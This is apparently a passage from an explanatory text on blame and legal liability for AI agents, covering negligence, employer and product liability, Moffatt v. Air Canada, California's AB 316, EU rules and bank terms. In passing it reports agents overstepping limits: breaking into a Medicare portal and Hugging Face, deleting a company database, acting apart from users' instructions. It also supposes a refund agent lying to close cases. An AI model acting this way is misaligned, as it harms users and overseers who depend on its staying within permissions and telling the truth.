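1. Was checking these payments her job, and did she know it?
2. Could she have discovered the error with reasonable effort in the time she had?
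3. Could she have stopped the payments, or got someone else to?
4. Would a competent colleague in the same conditions probably have done better?
5. Would the retailer have objected to the same conduct if no money had been lost?

The seeded errors help answer the fourth question. Suppose the reviewer approved five bad payments in a row. If reviewers with that workload normally catch 80% of such errors, the chance of missing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and her result needs explaining. If they normally catch 30%, the chance is 0.7⁵, or about 1 in 6, and her result is unremarkable. Both figures assume that the misses are independent. If all five payments involved the same ambiguous clause, someone who misread it once would misread it every time, and even the 1 in 3,000 figure would be weak evidence against her.

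The last question guards against hindsight. If reviewers had been approving claims after ten seconds for months, and their managers had praised their speed, the retailer can't fairly call ten seconds negligent only after a loss. Blaming Vasquez passes this test, since Uber would presumably have objected to an operator looking at her phone even if there had been no crash. But managers who seldom check the recordings have a weaker case when they object later.

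A fair objection is that this test gives overseers too many excuses. Nobody's working conditions are perfect, so a reviewer can always find some fault in them to blame. But some overseers are negligent. Imagine that the retailer's other reviewer had only 12 claims waiting on a Sunday, each with a full-size photograph attached, and approved them all in 40 seconds without opening any because he wanted to watch a football match. He had the time, information and power to review them properly. Excusing him would be unfair to colleagues who do the job properly and to the seller who lost money as a result.

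The test doesn't excuse him, because the answer to every question is yes, and the log of opened files would prove it. Better conditions make it easier to blame an overseer fairly, so an honest company has a self-interested reason to provide them. But they don't excuse anyone else. If he had done this every Sunday since the spring, the committee should discipline him and then ask Lindqvist why nobody had checked his review times.

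## Legal liability for what an agent does

Even if the audit committee decides that nobody at the retailer deserves blame for the bad weekend, the retailer may still owe the marketplace sellers their money.

Liability for what an agent does depends heavily on the kind of harm, as two invented claims show. Ana, who sells furniture through the retailer's marketplace, lost $3,000 when the refund agent paid false claims out of her account. Ben was collecting an order at the retailer's warehouse when a cart steered by another of the retailer's agents broke his leg. He has lost $40,000 in medical bills and wages, and a court would probably add $20,000 for pain. Since an agent is not a legal person, Ana and Ben each need a rule that holds a human or a company liable.

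Ana should start with her contract. If the retailer promised to charge her only for valid refunds, she has to prove the promise, the breach and the loss, but not that anyone was careless. But the retailer wrote the contract and may have limited what it owes her. Ben's order form probably has no terms about carts, so he needs tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts.

### Proving that somebody was careless

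In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of harm. Ben can easily show a duty, because businesses must take care not to injure their visitors. Ana will find this harder, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage, unless the claimant had a special relationship with the defendant.

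The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. If B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

B < P × L

Suppose the retailer could have tested the new model together with the new instructions for $400. An untested change has a 10% chance of causing a $10,000 failure, and the test would catch four out of five such failures. Skipping the test saves $400 but adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $800, so the retailer looks negligent. Courts seldom have such precise figures, but they often reason roughly this way.

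The agent's autonomy makes foreseeability only somewhat harder to judge, because the legal test is usually whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Lindqvist couldn't have predicted which claims the agent would get wrong, but wrong refunds are the most obvious harm a refund agent can do. Foreseeability is harder to judge when an agent deletes a company's database while fixing a login problem, as happened at PocketOS.

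Causation can also be hard to prove. To show that the new model and the new wording together caused the failure, Ana would have to run the same experiment as the retailer's investigators, but the retailer and the developer hold the records she would need.

### Treating the agent like an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. The claimant must show that the worker was an employee, committed a tort, and did so in a way closely enough connected with the job. A court could extend this rule to AI agents by analogy, reasoning that a company that profits from an agent's work should also bear the cost of the agent's mistakes.

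The analogy is imperfect because an agent has no legal duties and so can't commit a tort. The court would have to ask whether the same conduct would have been wrong if a person had done it. A human driver who failed to look and hit Ben would have been negligent, so the retailer would also have to pay for the harm the cart caused.

Employers usually aren't liable for what lawyers call a "frolic", such as a delivery driver's detour to visit a friend. An agent has no personal errands, so the employee analogy could give companies fewer excuses for agents than for people. For example, OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal while trying to complete its assigned task, and an employee who broke in for that reason might well still be acting in the course of the job. A company might reply that its agent is more like an independent contractor, since the developer runs the model, and that businesses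 generally aren't liable for contractors' wrongs. That reply seems weak for the retailer, which writes the refund agent's instructions and can stop it at any time.

Agency law decides when the acts of one party, the agent, bind another, the principal, mostly in making contracts. An outsider must show either that the principal gave the agent authority or that the principal led the outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it, which is called apparent authority. The leading American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in this legal sense. Its contracts can still bind the person or business using it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

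Suppose the refund agent offers Ana a $500 credit, though Lindqvist's signed permission allows at most $200. Ana has never seen the permission, and the retailer put the agent in charge of dealing with her, so the retailer should probably honour the offer. It wouldn't have to if she had tricked the agent into offering $50,000. Courts have little guidance for cases between these two. People know roughly what a shop assistant may promise and what only a manager may, but there is no such custom yet for agents.

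### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the company that made a product. In the United States, the claimant must usually prove that a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning caused the injury. To prove an unsafe design, Ben might show that the software could have slowed the cart near people at little cost. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

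An agent's mistake doesn't prove that it was defective, because even the best agent available would make some mistakes. Ben therefore needs test results and expert witnesses to show how the agent behaves in general. The developer may also argue that the retailer's instructions caused the accident. Ana would have little chance of winning a product liability claim, since product liability seldom covers purely financial losses like hers.

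For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, whoever carries them out must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. This is a form of strict liability, or liability without fault. American courts commonly require that the activity is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care. The claimant must also show that the harm came from the risk that makes the activity dangerous. Operating warehouse carts probably doesn't meet these requirements, and paying refunds certainly doesn't.

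The July test in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face is a better candidate for strict liability, but the damage wasn't physical. Unlike in most claims, the agent's autonomy helps the claimant here, because a developer who insists that nobody could have made its agent safe is describing the kind of activity for which the law imposes strict liability.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required him to ask before flying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, and that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible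 for its own actions".

In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

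The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that the information it gives customers is accurate. If it fails to, and a customer reasonably relies on the information and loses money, the company must pay. Negligence law does not usually cover purely financial losses, but this is one of the exceptions. Ana could use it if the refund agent had falsely told her that a customer had returned a sofa, and she had sent a replacement because of that. It fits less well if the agent simply took money from her account.

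The tribunal rejected the idea that a company can treat its own software as a separate party, but people cite the case more confidently than they should. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, so the tribunal didn't have to decide who is liable when software moves money or does something nobody at the company could have expected.

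### The defence that California bars

The California Legislature has since written that idea into law with *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, and it bars the defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Ben could therefore sue both the developer and the retailer, and neither could argue in its defense that the cart acted on its own.

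The law leaves other defences alone. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version because they feared it might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The final text expressly allows such evidence:

- *Causation.* The retailer can show that a mechanical brake failed and that the cart would have hit Ben whatever the software did.
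- *Foreseeability.* It can show that nobody had reason to expect this kind of accident, for example because the cart had stopped for people in thousands of varied tests.
- *Others' fault.* It can show that the developer changed the model without notice, or that Ben had climbed over a barrier.

How a jury divides fault among the defendants can greatly affect how much Ben recovers, even if he did nothing wrong. In California, each negligent defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses, but only its own share of the compensation for pain. Suppose a jury finds the retailer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, and the developer is bankrupt. Ben gets $54,000 from the retailer, made up of all $40,000 of his economic losses and 70% of the $20,000 for pain. He doesn't recover the developer's $6,000 share.

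Courts may find it difficult to separate the barred defence from the permitted ones. A defendant can't argue that the agent acted by itself but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and a good lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second. A judge can probably best tell them apart by asking what the defendant knew or could have found out. Evidence that the retailer tested the cart is much more relevant to that question than evidence that the cart is very autonomous.

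The law's direct effect will probably be modest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence the law bars, and it noted that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would not make that easier. But the law may save some claimants the cost of a long argument about machine autonomy.

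### What Europe's product rules cover

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new law on defective products, does more for people like Ben. It counts software as a product and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that develops an agent, or sells one under its own brand, is liable for the harm that a defect causes to people even if the company wasn't at fault, and can't use a contract to avoid this liability.

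Ben would still have to prove his injury, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts may take into account its ability to keep learning after release. The directive makes proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes the defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that Ben has shown to be likely.

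In most countries, a developer can still escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. But it can't normally blame a defect on a later software update if it controlled that update, so it would still be liable for a defect introduced by Thursday's new model.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction of data. It excludes business data, property used only for business, and purely financial losses, so it would not compensate Ana for her $3,000 or PocketOS for its database.

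There are sensible reasons for this limit. Product liability developed to deal with unsafe goods, and one software fault can cause financial losses to thousands of people who never dealt with the software's maker. Companies can also divide financial risks between themselves by contract. But most agents today work with money, messages and files, and few can physically injure anyone, so the directive fits an agent that steers a cart far better than one that pays refunds.

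### When a customer gives an agent her bank password

A third hypothetical person, Carla, gives a personal-finance agent her bank password and asks it to pay her rent. The agent sends $6,000 to the wrong account. Carla is in a worse position than Ana because she chose the agent herself, and the bank will say that the agent's instructions were hers.

The *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, states that customers "are responsible for any actions or errors" that result when an agent misinterprets their instructions. This applies even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". The bank will treat the agent's actions as the customer's own, has no duty to investigate whether they were valid, and expects the customer to monitor the agent.

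These terms date from March but attracted more attention on 13 October, when, as ActuIA reports, the bank warned that customers who hand their credentials to an agent would bear the losses. The same day, chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank was blocking outside agents from customer accounts. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) describes this policy.

The bank has a reasonable argument, since it didn't choose Carla's agent and can't see what she told it to do. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports from unnamed sources that some banks have found agents in customer accounts that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, and that many can't tell whether an agent's activity came from the user. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied seeing "rogue" agents on its platforms. But the bank's terms are harsher than ordinary agency law, which normally lets a principal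 escape a transaction that her human agent had no authority to make, unless she had led the other side to believe otherwise. Under the bank's terms, the agent's possession of Carla's password is enough to bind her.

American payment law may protect Carla. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a stolen card or password quickly. The act doesn't let consumers waive this protection by contract. But a transfer generally counts as authorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Carla might lose $50 or $6,000, depending on whether this rule also applies when the consumer gives access to software.

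The bank trade body CBA says it is uncertain how payment liability rules apply to AI agents. Lande (2026), writing for a law firm, thinks agent purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe, while FinRegLab warns in *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) that consumers may have to absorb losses. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, told Payments Dive that the rules on agents' mistakes "are not fully formed yet".

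The case is harder still if a criminal hijacks the agent. Digital Transactions describes a hypothetical case in which a compromised agent makes a large transfer that the customer never approved, through a session that looks legitimate to the bank. It finds no established way to divide the loss between the customer and the bank. Carla's position would be stronger than if the agent had made a mistake, because she authorised the agent and not the thief. She could also claim from the agent's developer if it was careless about security, but its terms of service may exclude such claims.

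### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. They could also have presumed that a company's carelessness caused its AI's output if the claimant showed that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent such harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. A breach of the AI Act's oversight duties could have met the first of these conditions. The company could then have tried to disprove the presumed link.

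The proposal wouldn't have introduced strict liability, so Ana would still have needed to show that the retailer was careless. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only where proof was excessively difficult. The proposal could have helped with purely financial losses, but only in countries whose negligence law already covers them.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed reluctance among national governments and said that no agreement was in sight. He also said that the AI Act and the new product rules cover parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

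Socialist and Green members want the liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, countered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also said repeatedly that the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

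The new product rules would already cover an agent that injured somebody as the charger did, so van Sparrentak's example doesn't show why Europe needs another law. But Kokalari's answer doesn't help victims. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, points out that its fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

The better argument for new rules comes from this year's break-ins. The product directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that entered the Medicare portal. Businesses also can't claim under the directive when an agent damages their systems. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development, which would address part of the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can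 carry out cyberattacks on their own, though a company may also propose such a framework to limit what it owes.

### Five scholarly answers

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch argues that existing law needs only refinement. He seems largely right about Ben, who has several possible claims and whose main difficulty is getting evidence. Courts have dealt with unpredictable employees, animals and machines for centuries. His view is less satisfying for Ana, because the law's reluctance to compensate financial losses is an old and deliberate policy that a small adjustment would not remove.

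Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address a different problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which is that some legal rules depend on what a person intended. Fraud, for example, usually requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The refund agent might falsely tell Ana that a customer returned a sofa, just to close the case. Nobody at the retailer meant to deceive her, and the agent has no intentions of the kind the law requires, so the company could escape a claim that it would have lost if an employee had told the same lie.

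Ayres and Balkin would close this loophole with objective standards. A court would either presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its conduct or ask whether the conduct was reasonable. They apply these standards to the people and companies behind the agent, who shouldn't owe a lighter duty of care because they replaced a human with software. This avoids the dispute over whether agents have minds, but somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable conduct for a new kind of agent.

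Daniel Gervais and John Nay keep the idea of intent but define it functionally, so that a court can infer it from the agent's behavior and attribute it to the principal. This resembles Dennett's method of predicting a thing's behavior by assuming that it is rational. If the agent had repeatedly told sellers whatever would close their cases fastest, a court could treat it as intending to mislead them and attribute that intent to the retailer. This would help Ana, who could bring claims that require intent, including fraud. The drawback is that the retailer might face a finding of fraud, with its stigma and perhaps extra damages, for a lie that no human there knew about. Companies already answer for some of their employees' lies, but those employees know they are lying.

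An analogy from Harvard compares AI agents to dogs and wolves. Traditionally, a dog's owner pays for a bite only if they were careless or knew the dog was dangerous, though many American states are now stricter. A wolf's keeper pays even if they were careful. The refund agent with its $200 limit seems more like a dog, and an agent with open internet access and hacking tools more like a wolf.

Liability rules for animals are an attractive model for agents because they become stricter as the danger grows. But an agent, unlike an animal, can change category overnight. PocketOS's coding agent became far more dangerous when it found an access token. Courts would probably have to classify an agent by its model, tools and permissions together. The old rule about known danger also suits agents, since a company whose logs record one bad incident can't claim to be surprised by the next.

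Porcaro argues for strict liability. Ana and Ben would not have to prove carelessness, so they would avoid most of the dispute over logs and test results. The rule also covers losses that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the refund agent makes ten wrong decisions a day and half of them cost a seller $50 each, for a total of $91,250 a year. Under negligence law, the sellers bear this loss if the retailer took reasonable care, but under strict liability the retailer pays, which gives it a reason to consider whether the agent is worth its full cost.

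One objection is that the costs could deter a small firm from using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff did. But employers already pay for their employees' negligence, so the added cost may be smaller than it seems.

Applied to the two claims, and leaving Ana's contract aside, the five answers would probably work out like this:

| Approach | Ana's $3,000 | Ben's broken leg |
|---|---|---|
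| Herbosch: refine existing law | The retailer, if it was careless and owed her a duty to protect her money; otherwise Ana bears the loss | The retailer if it was careless, or the developer if the product was defective |
| Ayres and Balkin: objective standards | The retailer, if a reasonable business would have prevented the payments | Whichever of the retailer and the developer failed to take reasonable care |
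| Gervais and Nay: functional intent | The retailer, if the agent's behaviour amounted to deceiving her | No change, because the cart wasn't trying to hit him |
| Dogs and wolves | The retailer, if it was careless or knew of the fault | The retailer in any case if the cart counts as a wolf; otherwise only if it was careless or knew of the danger |
| Porcaro: strict liability | The retailer, provided the rule covers financial losses | The retailer or the developer, depending on whom the rule makes liable |

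Ben has a reasonable chance of compensation under almost all of these theories. Ana's chances often depend less on which theory a court adopts than on whether the law covers her financial loss at all. Strict liability that covers only physical harm would not help her.

Carla's case is awkward for any approach that holds the principal responsible, because she is the principal. If the law attributes the agent's conduct to her, or treats her like the owner of a dog, she bears the loss. She needs a rule that makes the developer or the bank liable.

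### Losses that nobody has to repay

Purely financial losses outside a contract are the largest group of losses that liability law tends not to cover, and they are the kind that agents handling payments are most likely to cause. A contract can fill this gap only for people who have one, and the stronger party usually writes the terms. Someone like Carla, who has contracts with both the developer and the bank, may still find that each contract makes her bear the loss.

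Other losses are too small to pursue. A seller who wrongly loses $12 won't hire an expert to examine an agent's logs. Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal for such disputes and the facts were simple. If 10,000 people each lose $12, the company keeps $120,000 unless they can sue together. JPMorgan Chase's agreement bars customers from class actions unless they opt out of its arbitration clause within 60 days, though they can still go to a small claims court.

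Where the law requires fault, a victim also bears the loss if everyone was careful. The disabled drivers whose permits the city's agent misread might win their appeals and get their fines back, but nobody would have to compensate them for the days they spent appealing. Even a victim with a perfect claim will recover little if the developer is bankrupt or nobody can find the operator. If the agent Crabby Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was false and damaged his reputation, he might have had a claim for defamation, but at first he could not have named a defendant.

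A company can fill some of these gaps without new laws. The retailer could promise to repay its sellers for every wrong refund, whether or not anyone was careless. It would then bear the $91,250 a year that negligence law would leave with the sellers. Because many sellers won't notice a missing $50, the retailer should also promise to look for the errors itself and repay sellers without waiting for a complaint.
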